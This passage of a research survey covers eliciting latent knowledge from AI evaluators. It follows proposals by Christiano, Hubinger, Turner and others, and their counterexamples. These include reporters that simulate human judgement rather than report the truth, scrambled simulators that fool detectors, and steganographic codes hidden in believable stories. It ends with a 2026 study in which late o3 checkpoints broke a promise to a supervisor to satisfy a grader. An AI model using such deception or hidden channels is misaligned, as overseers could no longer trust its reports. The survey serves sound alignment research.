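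At best this produces a tie. The saving can't exceed the length of the translator head, because the network could always force agreement by building a copy of the translator into the rest of itself. Christiano therefore needed something else to favour honesty.

### Breaking the tie with better labels

His answer was to use two labelling processes: a simple one, in which a single person answers, and a careful one, in which a team consults extra footage, other witnesses and AI assistants. The heads have to agree only on a small set of questions that the single person gets right. The head that gives the network's answers must also match the labels on a larger set, which includes some questions where the careful team caught the single person's mistakes.

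Suppose simulating the single person takes 1,000 bits, simulating the team takes 2,000, and translating still takes 10,000.

| Head that gives the answers | Head it is compared with | Fits all the labels? | Bits beyond the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Single person | Yes | 1,000 |
| Translator | Team | Yes | 2,000 |
| Team | Team | Yes | 2,000 |
| Team | Single person | Yes | More than 1,000, if the two usually agree |
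| Single person | Any | No | n/a |

The honest combination in the top row is now the shortest that fits. This depends on the team being harder to simulate than the single person. Christiano thought this was likely if the team used AI assistants as large as the network itself, since a network can't easily simulate something its own size. He called the full set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

This also requires labels that never contradict the translator. Christiano aimed for labels with no mistakes that the network could identify, since he did not expect perfect ones. If people miss a chair hidden behind a table and the network does not represent the chair either, the wrong label does no harm, because neither head could have predicted the mistake. A wrong label is dangerous when the network represents both the chair and the reason people overlooked it. These are the learnable mistakes in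 Friedl and colleagues' theorem. Christiano hoped to find them by questioning the network about why a label might be wrong.

Even correct labels can favour simulating people if training rewards exact imitation. A comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a network has to understand how people think to predict which of many correct wordings a person would use. Christiano suggested avoiding this by penalising only clearly worse answers, though he wrote that this approach still had many problems.

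### Other conditions can save more bits

Hubinger worked on the scheme with Christiano and analysed it as a contest between a defender, who proposes a training method, and an attacker, who looks for a dishonest network with a shorter description. The attacker has many options, because the part of the network chosen first can impose any condition on the rest, not only agreement with an honest head.

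A dishonest network could instead include a condition that its picture of the world be logically consistent. That condition is short and rules out a vast number of candidates. The defender can demand both consistency and agreement, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency alone saves 4,000 of the 10,000 bits that agreement would have saved, the honest network is 4,000 bits longer than the dishonest one. Hubinger suggests imposing the conditions in several rounds, so that consistency can also shorten the translator's description, but he had not worked out whether this would be enough.

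Conditions that refer to the training data are worse still. A dishonest network could require its predictor to work out one part of every training video from another. Almost any predictor that passes must already describe the world in detail, including how people use language, so agreement with the translator saves hardly anything more. Hubinger thought this was probably the most damaging attack on the original scheme.

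He proposed to fix this by testing whether the heads agree on all possible inputs instead of on the training data, perhaps with a second network that searches for disagreements. But people would get many of those inputs wrong, so the heads should have to agree only on questions that a person ought to understand. This requires a definition of "ought to understand". If it just means that the person gives the right answer, the condition adds no constraint, because the heads then have to agree only where they already do.

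The human model can also pass the test by modelling a person who understands nothing. There is then no question that this person ought to understand, so the heads never have to agree. Suppose such a model takes 50 bits to specify. At least one human model in $2^{50}$ then passes the test, so the condition can save at most 50 bits, far short of the 10,000 the translator needs to recover. Hubinger considered this basically fatal to the repaired version. The most promising fix was to define the test without reference to the human model, for instance by requiring the heads to agree on a fixed class of basic facts about the world.

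Two further problems affect the scheme:

- **The cost of dividing the network.** Agreement saves bits only if the first stage leaves the human model blank, and specifying which parameters to leave blank may itself take many bits. Hubinger thought that networks able to grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size, might avoid this.
- **Human models that avoid difficult situations.** If the simulated people never choose to live for a million years, the network needn't describe how someone that old would answer questions. Developers could stop the agreement test from rewarding a simpler world. By Hubinger's calculation, this gives the intended human model a factor-of-two advantage, which may be too little.

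Nobody in these exchanges trained a network this way. Christiano doubted that the details would hold up, and he warned in a comment on Hubinger's analysis that larger problems would very likely make the whole family of approaches fail. The central idea reappeared later that year in the specificity penalty.

### Routing the forecast through a human model

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, tried to make honest translation useful to the predictor. His design has the predictor do part of its forecasting through a frozen human model, the imitator. The predictor first works on the video for part of its time limit. An encoder then writes the predictor's conclusions into the imitator as beliefs, the imitator reasons from them as a person would, and a decoder passes the results back to the predictor, which finishes the forecast. With a limit of 90 steps, the predictor might run for 30, the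 imitator for 30, and the predictor again for 30. The encoder then writes the predictor's final state into the imitator, and the reporter answers questions by looking up the imitator's beliefs.

Training adjusts everything except the imitator, so the encoder now has to do the translating. Better translation makes the forecasts more accurate, so training favours it. For example, if the predictor has inferred that a thief is behind the door, an imitator given that belief can help predict what the thief will do next. The reporter only has to learn how a person answers a question from a given set of beliefs, so its task is small and does not grow with the predictor.

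Turner considered several ways to cheat and adjusted the training to block them.

| How the encoder could cheat | Turner's reply |
|---|---|
| It simulates a person watching the predicted video and copies that person's beliefs into the imitator. | The imitator contributes nothing new, so its 30 steps are wasted and the forecasts get worse. |
| It translates honestly during the forecast but simulates a person at the end, when the reporter is about to answer. | Training picks the hand-off times at random, sometimes at the very beginning or end, so the encoder can't tell the two situations apart. |
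| It plants beliefs that give the right answers if the reporter asks at once, but otherwise develop into some unrelated calculation. | Training runs the imitator for a random number of steps before the reporter asks. |

Turner was less sure about an encoder that translates honestly only when a person could understand the scene. Such an encoder would answer every training question correctly, because people can label only scenes they understand. He thought training was unlikely to produce it, but accepted that it might count as a counterexample under ELK's worst-case rules.

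Hubinger found a counterexample that Turner accepted. The encoder could work out what a few extra cameras in the room would show and give the imitator those views, instead of translating the predictor's state. On scenes that people understand, the imaginary footage gives the imitator an accurate picture, so it answers correctly and helps with the forecast about as much as honest translation would. But a perfect fake diamond would look real in that footage too. The imitator would answer that the diamond was safe, even though the predictor's state showed that it was gone.

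The Alignment Research Center received similar proposals in its competition and objected that the most efficient way to use a human model may be to give it an invented situation. The encoder could describe a room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, and make everything that happens next depend on the result. The human model would then mostly carry out that calculation, and its beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

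The invented room would still have to answer the training questions correctly, and a concern that Turner credits to Leo Gao suggests how it could. The encoder could simulate a person to get the expected answers, store them in one part of the imitator, and use the rest as working space for the forecast. For a sufficiently advanced predictor, this would take less work than honest translation and leave more time for forecasting.

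Turner still liked the design, partly because developers could leave the imitator out of the forecast after training and use it only to answer questions, so it should not make forecasts worse. But he thought there was a 90 per cent chance that every simple version has counterexamples. His analysis also assumed that the imitator perfectly imitates the person who labels the data, and he worried about whether the method would still work if the imitated person were less intelligent.

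### What happens when networks have to pass through language

*ELK contest submission* makes a similar proposal, in which the predictor's internal state has to pass through an interface that answers questions in ordinary language. Researchers have since built a related system, the natural language autoencoder. One network describes a model's internal activations in words, another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The autoencoder doesn't involve a human model, but the hope is much the same as Turner's, that a channel people can read will carry honest information because the system relies on that information.

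In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that training made descriptions of a model's activations more useful for predicting its behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. An alternative method rewards the describing network for narrowing down the range of activations that fit its description, instead of for reproducing a single activation. In tests on three model families, this method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

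Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the test itself is flawed, because a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, and a false description can provide that as well as a true one. If the two networks used "the diamond is blue" as their signal for a covered camera, the reconstruction could be perfect, but a person reading the description would learn nothing about the camera. Turner's encoder has less freedom, because a fixed human model has to reason from what it writes, but the imaginary cameras show that this doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

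### Using a human model as a detector

A reporter that simulates human judgement has to reason as a person would, so its workings should resemble those of a model known to predict people. Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's competition proposed penalising reporters for this resemblance. Developers could train an extra network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if that network succeeds. They could also measure how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and the known predictor.

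An honest reporter's answers also match people's answers whenever people are right, so the test needs some human behaviour that is unrelated to reporting well. The training data leave out questions people are unsure about, so one option is to predict people's answers to those questions. Another is to predict how confident people say they are.

The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator. It gives the same answers as the ordinary simulator, but its workings are too scrambled to be useful for any other task. Cryptographers widely believe that a very strong form of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. Such scrambling would leave the extra network with only the reporter's answers to use. ARC adds that much simpler scrambling would defeat the tests that entrants proposed.

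As with the specificity penalty, a scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the translator. Suppose scrambling adds 50 units to the simulator's 100. At ten layers of abstraction the translator takes 200 units, so the scrambled simulator has the lower complexity penalty. It also avoids the penalty for resembling a human model. The known human model doesn't help detect it, because unscrambling the reporter could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A reporter that passes the test might therefore be honest or a scrambled simulator.

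The detector could also penalise honest reporters. Christiano's two-headed scheme relies on an honest translator revealing a lot about how people use language. An extra network could use the same information to predict people, so honest translation would probably still incur some penalty.

The method is more practical when developers can name the unwanted feature in advance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) contaminated a reward model's training data so that a sycophantic phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. An ordinary reward model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, especially when much of the data was contaminated. Explicitly correcting for the phrase reduced its influence. Developers have no such phrase to look for when a reporter simulates people.

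### Modelling what raters believe

A separate model of human raters can also help developers interpret feedback. Raters approved of the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball because they believed it had succeeded. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling that belief, so that training rewards grasping the ball rather than appearing to grasp it.

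They assume that people value events by adding up features, such as "the ball was grasped", each with its own reward $R_j$. Let $b_j$ be how strongly the rater believes feature $j$ is present and $t_j$ how strongly it really is. Then

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_j b_j R_j, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_j t_j R_j$$

Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a video in which the hand only hovers in front of the ball. An ordinary reward model learns that hovering is worth 10. If developers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball ($b = 1$) when it had not ($t = 0$), they can infer that a grasp is worth 10 and that this video was worth 0.

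The method can't recover the value of something that raters never notice. If no rater ever believes that a camera has been tampered with, the feedback fits equally well whether tampering is worth 100 points or minus 100. But raters don't need to catch every attempt, because a clumsy one that they notice can reveal how they value tampering, and the same value then applies to the attempts they miss. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true values if every combination of features that can occur can be made by adding and scaling the combinations that raters believe in.

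Nobody has a list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of two large AI models instead. One model processes what really happened, and the other, the belief model, should represent what the rater believes. Developers fit a simple formula that predicts the feedback from the belief model's activations, then score behaviour by applying the same formula to the other model's activations. The belief model helps interpret the feedback but isn't used in the final scoring, so the evaluator can't use it as a shortcut.

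The difficulty is getting a model to share people's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest three ways:

- If raters are wrong only because they can't see something, the same model can serve both purposes, provided developers show it only what the raters saw when they fit the formula.
- Developers can prompt or fine-tune a model to think like a typical human evaluator, although it may imitate people's answers while its activations still represent the truth.
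- They can use an earlier, less capable version of the model, in the hope that it misses the same things as the raters.

Suppose a fake diamond fools the rater, who gives positive feedback, but the belief model's activations represent it as fake. The formula then learns that fakes are good, so the resulting evaluator would give high scores to the trick that the method was meant to expose.

Lang and Forré report no experiments. They assume that the model processing what really happened is capable enough to represent everything people care about, and that a simple linear formula can translate between its features and people's. The first assumption is reasonable for the SmartVault's predictor, but the second is strong if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, which is also when complexity penalties fail.

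Some evidence suggests that raters' beliefs about an AI system's abilities affect their judgements in practice. A rater who thinks a robot is clumsy might prefer it to take the long way round an obstacle, even if it could safely take the short one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found, in a study with human participants, that changing such beliefs changed which behaviour people preferred. Its simulations and theory show that mistaken beliefs can lead to worse policies, but the paper did not test a correction in full RLHF training.

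Evaluation-conditioned training is similar to this approach but simpler, using a written label instead of the belief model. Harris and colleagues tested it on arithmetic. When they varied the label after training, the model agreed with wrong answers more often as the label described a more permissive evaluator. The model had therefore learned to treat the rater's bias as separate from the task, at least in the runs where training worked. But developers have to know about a bias before they can describe it in a label.

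Other recent systems keep a frozen model beside a learned evaluator for a different purpose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the original language model to stop a reward model from losing general knowledge while it trains on a weaker model's labels. The copy does not represent the raters, and developers discard it after training.

A frozen model of raters could also go out of date as the policy changes. In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) compared a fixed reward model with one that kept training alongside the generator. The gap between the scores of real and generated videos grew during training with the fixed model, but stayed near zero with the updated one. Because equal scores don't guarantee equal quality, *CoRe* also compares the videos' features directly as a second check. A belief model would face a similar problem if the policy began to mislead people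 in new ways, because developers would need fresh evidence of what people believed when they saw the new outputs.

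## Does restricting the questions keep an evaluator honest?

Restricting the questions does not by itself keep an evaluator honest, because a human simulator answers easy questions as well as a direct translator does. The restrictions remove some of the simulator's advantages, though. People mislabel easy questions less often, and lenient scoring stops training from rewarding imitation of people's phrasing. Allowing only a few possible answers also leaves less room for hidden messages, which become a danger once training rewards a reporter for being informative. But a reporter can still send them by choosing which believable story to tell.

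### Training only on questions people can answer

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano sets out the simplest restriction, which is to train only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope the AI is honest on the rest, as in the SmartVault example. Suppose an AI buys a share because it expects a merger, based on a month of talks between executives at the two companies. An honest AI would mention the merger and the talks when asked, but nobody outside the companies could label those answers, so developers would leave such questions out of training.

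After seven years of conversations, Christiano had the impression that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some version of this to work. Many alignment researchers, however, are very sceptical of the whole project. Christiano thought it was too early to give up and wanted to find the simplest case in which the strategy fails.

The restriction excludes most wrong labels, but both reporters still get a perfect score on the remaining questions. Changing the scoring rule may not help either. Christiano points out that under any rule, a reporter could learn to do whatever scores well, so it would be honest only where honesty scored well.

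### Could simple facts be enough to judge a plan?

Developers could also restrict the questions they ask the reporter once it is in use. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. It covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. The reporter doesn't have to explain unfamiliar technology or settle borderline cases.

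For example, suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "seven" when asked for a random number. The reporter may attribute this to chance, since people had no better explanation before. But if a machine has replaced Bob's memory and makes him answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a report that he learned the answer at school would be plainly false. It matters why things look normal. People who appear safe on camera may really be safe, or someone may have played a video in front of the lens or replaced them with actors.

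An appendix to the ELK report argues that such mundane facts could be enough to score even very ambitious plans. Nobody would ask the AI how good a plan's long-term consequences are. Instead, the scoring would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI predicts the futures that different plans would lead to. A person asks simple questions about what happens to her in each over the next day, such as whether she has eaten and whether anyone has hurt her.
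2. She picks the future version of herself that she would most trust to make decisions. If one plan leaves her fed and another leaves her hungry, she will probably pick the first.
3. The AI predicts which later version that future self would pick, and repeats this many times.
4. The last person in the chain judges the original plan.

Each choice requires only simple facts about a short period, but the person at the end may have had many years to work out what a good future looks like. Borderline cases shouldn't matter much, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong and the AI should have avoided that future.

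The argument assumes that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans, and that people are willing to postpone the hard questions. Small mistakes could also accumulate along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people take the same risk whenever they make choices that affect who they become.

Subtle manipulation is a more serious gap. Suppose someone designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to decide to devote her life to making paperclips. Simple questions about each day would reveal nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing her with versions of herself who had seen other advertisements. If nearly all of them think the paperclip plan is bad, the AI can discount the version who likes it.

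The scheme needs more than narrow elicitation, because the AI must also predict what people would think in situations that never happen. Taking the majority view can also go wrong, because if most possible changes to the air would slowly drive people mad, most of the alternative versions of those people would be mad. The proposed fix is to give more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. Christiano and colleagues present the scheme as a rough illustration, so it makes it plausible, but does not establish, that simple facts could be enough.

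### One reporter for each question

If a few simple facts are enough, developers could train a separate reporter for each question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator would then need only the part of its dictionary about diamonds and rooms. But the simulator would still need a nearly complete model of how people think, because almost anything in the video could affect what they believe about the diamond.

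In the earlier example, the simulator had a complexity of 100 units and the full translator needed 20 units per layer of abstraction. Suppose the diamond question uses only a tenth of the dictionary.

| Layers of abstraction | Full translator | Diamond-only translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 120 | 100 |

A complexity penalty favors the narrow translator over the simulator for predictors of up to 50 layers, instead of five. However, the translator's complexity still grows with each layer while the simulator's stays the same, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favors the simulator even when the reporter answers only one question. A penalty on computing time can fail in the same way.

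One reliable narrow reporter would still be valuable, because developers could train a general reporter and require the two to agree. Requiring agreement achieves little unless developers already trust one of the reporters. The Alignment Research Center received proposals to train many reporters and keep those that agreed with the rest. It objected that if training favors human simulators, they will tend to outnumber any translators, so a test of agreement will benefit them more.

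### Penalising only answers that are clearly worse

Even a question with an obvious answer can favour the simulator if the reporter has to match a person's exact words. Suppose there are four chairs in a room, and people write "four" 60 per cent of the time, "4" 30 per cent and "there are four" 10 per cent. An honest reporter that has the right number but hasn't learned how people phrase it might give each wording a probability of one third. Its average error is 1.58 bits per question. A simulator that has learned these frequencies averages 1.30 bits. Over 10,000 such questions, the simulator's total error is nearly 3,000 bits lower, only because it predicts the wording better.

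Christiano's variant removes this reward for imitation. The reporter gives an answer $A$, the developers generate an alternative $A'$, and the loss is

$$\text{loss}(A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A \text{ is unambiguously worse than } A' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

None of the three wordings is clearly worse than another, so they all get a loss of zero. "Seven" is clearly worse than "four", so it gets a loss of one. If the labels are good enough, an honest answer should never be labelled clearly worse than an alternative.

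Probabilities are a problem for this rule. If a reporter says there is a 10 per cent chance that the diamond will stay in the room, and it does stay, nobody can be sure that 90 per cent would have been a better answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest having the predictor sample one course of events and asking the reporter about that. The answer is then yes or no, and repeating the process many times recovers the probability.

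The rule removes one of the simulator's advantages but doesn't give the translator any, since both reporters can have a loss of zero. It also fails when people are confident but wrong, as they would be about the perfect fake.

Restricting a reporter to a few possible answers also takes phrasing out of the score. If it can only answer yes or no, knowledge of how people write doesn't improve its score, and its answers are easier to check, much like a yes-or-no criterion in a rubric. But the simulator can answer yes or no too, so several entries in ARC's competition tried to reward a property that honest answers seem to have and simulated ones lack.

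### Rewarding answers that vary

When two plans produce the same video but only one keeps the diamond safe, the translator gives different answers about them, while the simulator gives the same answers for both. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state.

A simulator can get this reward by answering at random. It works out which stories a person would find consistent with the video, then picks one using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. Its answers vary with the internal state but don't reflect what happened. Random answers may vary more than honest ones. If a theft occurs in one plan out of 100, an honest yes-or-no answer about it carries only 0.08 bits on average, whereas a coin flip carries one bit. If simulation is much simpler than translation, it remains simpler with the random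 seed added.

### Rewarding answers that help a second AI

Random answers are useless to anyone who has to act on them. The most common fix was to give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if those answers helped the second AI with some task. The task was usually to guess the predictor's internal activations, but in other versions it was to forecast future footage, or to attack or defend the sensors. The idea is most plausible when the second AI has little computing power, because it would then struggle to extract anything from answers the reporter had scrambled.

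But the reporter and the second AI can develop a code that hides messages in innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. One easy way is to vary the wording. If an answer has ten places where either of two words would do, the choices can carry ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 messages, without changing the meaning. Another easy way is to use questions whose answers people can't check. Twenty yes-or-no questions about what a robber did before reaching the building could distinguish about a million messages, and no label would contradict any of the answers.

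Restricting the reporter to yes-or-no answers therefore prevents the first trick but not the second. The code can also carry more information than honest answers would, unless the true answers are as unpredictable as possible.

Giving the answers to a person instead of a second AI would prevent a private code, but it would favour the simulator in another way. The Alignment Research Center points out that the simulator has already forecast the whole video and describes a world that would produce it and that works as people expect. Someone trying to predict the footage would find this description more useful than the truth.

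The natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words, is structured much like the most common competition entries. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that these descriptions helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. But the descriptions can be false, so *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* recommends checking recurring themes independently. It also warns against rewarding models for descriptions that look harmless, because models could learn to satisfy the reader.

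### Making the predictor depend on the answers

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes for a version in which the second AI, the forecaster, makes the system's own forecasts. The reporter studies the first part of the video and the planned actions. The forecaster can't see the reporter's internal workings and has to predict the rest of the video by asking it questions. Training rewards accurate forecasts and keeps the reporter's answers close to people's answers on questions they can label.

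Suppose a thief sticks a picture over the lens, and the picture will later fall off. If a reporter bases its answers only on what a person would have noticed so far, it says all is well, and the forecaster predicts more footage of a safe diamond. A translator tells the forecaster about the picture, which improves the forecast. If enough training cases require more understanding than people have, honest answers should produce better forecasts.

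The forecaster could avoid relying on this understanding by asking only what the camera has shown and working out the rest for itself. The reporter could also hide information in its answers. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar therefore proposed penalising answers that are long or unpredictable, along with questions and answers that don't resemble human ones. With only the first two penalties, training would minimise

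$$\text{forecast error} + \lambda \cdot \text{answer length} + \mu \cdot \text{answer entropy}$$

where entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the size of the penalties. The length term resembles the response-length penalty for chatbots, but it shortens the evaluator's own answers.

Suppose the length penalty is 1.5 bits per word. A padding word that hides one bit through a choice between two synonyms then adds less to the reporter's score than the penalty takes away, so the reporter has no reason to add it. But the reporter would also drop an honest ten-word detail that improved the forecast by 12 bits, because the penalty for it would be 15 bits. This makes the predictor less accurate, which competing developers might not accept. The loss could be small if a short summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, contains most of the information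 useful for the forecast.

The length penalty doesn't affect messages hidden in words the answer needs anyway. The entropy penalty should discourage those messages if coded answers are less predictable than honest ones, but they may not be. For example, if robbers leave by the front and back doors equally often, honest answers about which door they used are as unpredictable as a code that uses "front" and "back" to mean something else.

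A length penalty may favour a false answer. Suppose a thief has hacked a camera so that it shows a safe diamond for the rest of the video. "The diamond is safe" predicts the footage just as well as "the thief has hacked the camera to show a safe diamond", and it is shorter.

### Checking answers against one another

Developers can make codes harder to use by checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent. If it reports that the robber left by the back door, it should also report that the door was unlocked or broken. A reporter that fitted each answer to its code separately would soon produce contradictions.

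Developers can also compare answers about different situations. They might find two plans with almost identical actions and footage, except that tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it is probably a simulator.

Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result from complexity theory. A checker with limited time can verify far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. Like suspects in separate rooms, each prover has to give answers consistent with the other's without knowing what the other was asked. A reporter that answers one question at a time is in a similar position.

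Entrants in ARC's competition suggested two more checks of this kind. One tests whether answers change smoothly. For example, a thief might attempt ten thefts, putting a fake picture in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up entirely between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The simulator's answer about the diamond is "gone" for the first nine attempts and jumps to "safe" for the tenth.

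To use this as a penalty, developers need to measure when two situations are nearly the same. The obvious measure, how close the predictor's internal states are, could fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too, and the penalty could favour the simulator.

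In the other check, developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches one of the reporter's answers from, say, "the door is locked" to "the door is open". They then rerun the later calculations to see whether the reporter's other answers change sensibly. A dishonest reporter can pass by monitoring one small part of the predictor's state. Normally it simulates a person looking at the video. If the monitored part has changed, it treats the change as an instruction, such as "suppose the door is open", and simulates a person answering under that assumption. Changing the monitored part is then the smallest change that switches the answer, so the check uses that change and the reporter passes.

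A simulator can also fake patterns across many cases. In the earlier example about computer memory, it gave itself away by almost never reporting tampering and a successful defence together. Christiano and colleagues describe how it could hide this:

1. It starts with the answers a person would give.
2. It looks for pairs of events that its answers link in a suspicious way.
3. It adjusts the answers to weaken those links, while keeping them consistent with the footage.

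To know which way to adjust its faked answers, the reporter has to work out where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take too long, but a model of the world slightly better than a person's might be enough. Suppose a person's model has size 1, the better model size 2 and the predictor size one trillion. If running time is proportional to size, a million runs of the better model take 1/500,000 as long as one run of the predictor. The faked answers could look more consistent than honest ones, because people's expectations contain errors that an honest reporter would contradict.

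### Hiding a message in a believable story

A reporter can send a message without contradicting itself by choosing a complete story and keeping to it. Suppose a person can't tell from the footage whether the robber had an accomplice, whether he left by the back door or whether anyone tampered with the camera. Suppose also that the person finds the eight possible stories equally likely.

The reporter and the second AI could learn a code in which each story stands for one of eight patterns in the predictor's activity. If the sixth pattern occurs, the reporter tells the sixth story and answers every further question to match. The second AI can then tell which pattern occurred, which may help it more than the truth about the robbery would. People hear a story that is consistent and believable but probably false. If the patterns are equally common, each story also comes up as often as people expect,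 so they would notice nothing odd by comparing many cases.

The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantially more pessimistic assumption than simple steganography, because it may be too hard to find a complete, believable story that also encodes the right message. It therefore gave prizes to proposals that only this harder counterexample defeated, and honourable mentions to those that failed against simple codes.

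Developers could avoid asking about details unrelated to the task, such as events on the far side of the Moon, since a reporter could invent those freely. But they can't exclude every uncertain detail, because when tampering is possible, the footage necessarily leaves many facts open, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

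## Does hiding information keep an evaluator tied to human judgement?

Hiding information can slow gaming, but no version of it reliably keeps an evaluator accurate. Developers could hide facts about people from an AI so that it can't learn to simulate them, but its training data would reveal many of those facts anyway. They could also hide part of the predictor's state from the reporter, but every version proposed so far has a counterexample. In experiments with language models, two simpler methods have reduced gaming but not stopped it. One passes each answer through an information bottleneck before the reward model scores it, and the other leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step.

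### Keeping facts about people out of the model

If an AI knew nothing about people, a human simulator would have no human model to reuse, and honest translation might be easier to learn. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant gave broader reasons for trying to build advanced AI without human models.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns independent checks. Suppose a system designs transport networks, and half its designs are good. Auditors approve 95 per cent of the good designs and 5 per cent of the bad ones, so an approved design is good 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the system also has information about what convinces auditors, and its bad designs pass as often as its good ones. An approved design is then good only half the time, so the audit is useless. They compare this to a student who prepares by studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

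Leaving out the human model doesn't completely remove the pressure towards misleading designs. If developers reject flawed designs and adjust the system until one passes, they are still selecting for flaws they can't see. But they adjust it far less often than a training algorithm does, so the pressure is weaker.

Human models could also make programming errors more dangerous. If a mistake reverses the sign of the objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will probably do less harm than one meant to satisfy people's deepest preferences. A system that understands people well is also closer to being able to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant add, more speculatively, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer or might pursue goals of its own.

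Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why avoiding human models is hard. A transport network is for people, so the task of designing one is hard to state without describing them. Puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Without a human model, developers would have to specify exactly what they want, and such specifications usually leave out something important. Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments for avoiding human models decisive, but they wanted more practical research on how to do it. For example, they suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds, where it would be less likely to learn about people than from human text and video. Today's language models learn mostly from human text, so this approach would mean starting again with a very different kind of system.

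### Why the facts would leak

In 2021 Christiano considered whether hiding information about people, or about the training process, would prevent human simulators. He agreed that an AI with no information about people could not reuse a human model. But he thought some information would always leak, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts they find natural. A simulator could use these clues to predict people's answers, while a translator might have no use for them. Moderate leaks might be harmless, but he was uncomfortable relying on that.

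The labels also leak information about human judgement, and developers can't prevent this, because a reporter is trained on people's answers to questions and enough answers reveal how people picture the world. In Christiano's two-headed network, the simulator head took 1,000 bits to describe, and 10,000 yes-or-no labels can contain up to ten times as much information. A reporter could therefore learn to infer people's beliefs from the footage even if it started out knowing nothing about people.

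Christiano worried more generally about "security through obscurity", or relying on an attacker not knowing how a system works. Developers would be trying to keep a fixed set of facts from an AI that kept getting better at working things out. Cryptographers avoid this by assuming that attackers know the method and keeping only a key secret. A random 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so knowing how the cipher works doesn't make the key easy to guess.

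Christiano sometimes hoped that the training process could become too complex for a simulator to reason about. He imagined that the complexity would come from other AI systems used in training, such as assistants that help people check answers. Developers could make those systems more powerful as the model improved, so predicting the labels might stay hard even for a model that knew exactly how training worked. He compared this to hiding a key, or giving the defender more computing power than the attacker, whereas concealing how training works is more like hiding the details of the protocol.

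It would also be hard to check that the facts had stayed hidden. Developers could train an adversary to extract facts about people from the model's internal state, and penalise the model whenever the adversary succeeded. But an adversary trained to answer questions about people might learn the facts for itself, in which case its success would not show that the model contained them. If developers limited the adversary's time or computing power to prevent this, it might miss facts that the model had disguised, much as it would miss a scrambled simulator.

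Christiano concluded that hiding information was probably not a good way to prevent simulation. He strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. But hiding information would defeat some of his specific arguments that honesty is hard to learn, so he was willing to return to it if everything else failed.

### What models do with knowledge of their graders

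Language models can already learn a lot about how developers grade them, and this knowledge can change what they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other read the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate.

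If $R$ is how often a model does something, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants it, other party doesn't}) - R(\text{other party wants it, grader doesn't})$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader when the grader and a second party disagree. Including the second party matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might treat those preferences as everyone's.

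In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish the task. The researchers ran the test on two checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, one saved early in the run and one late.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
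| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

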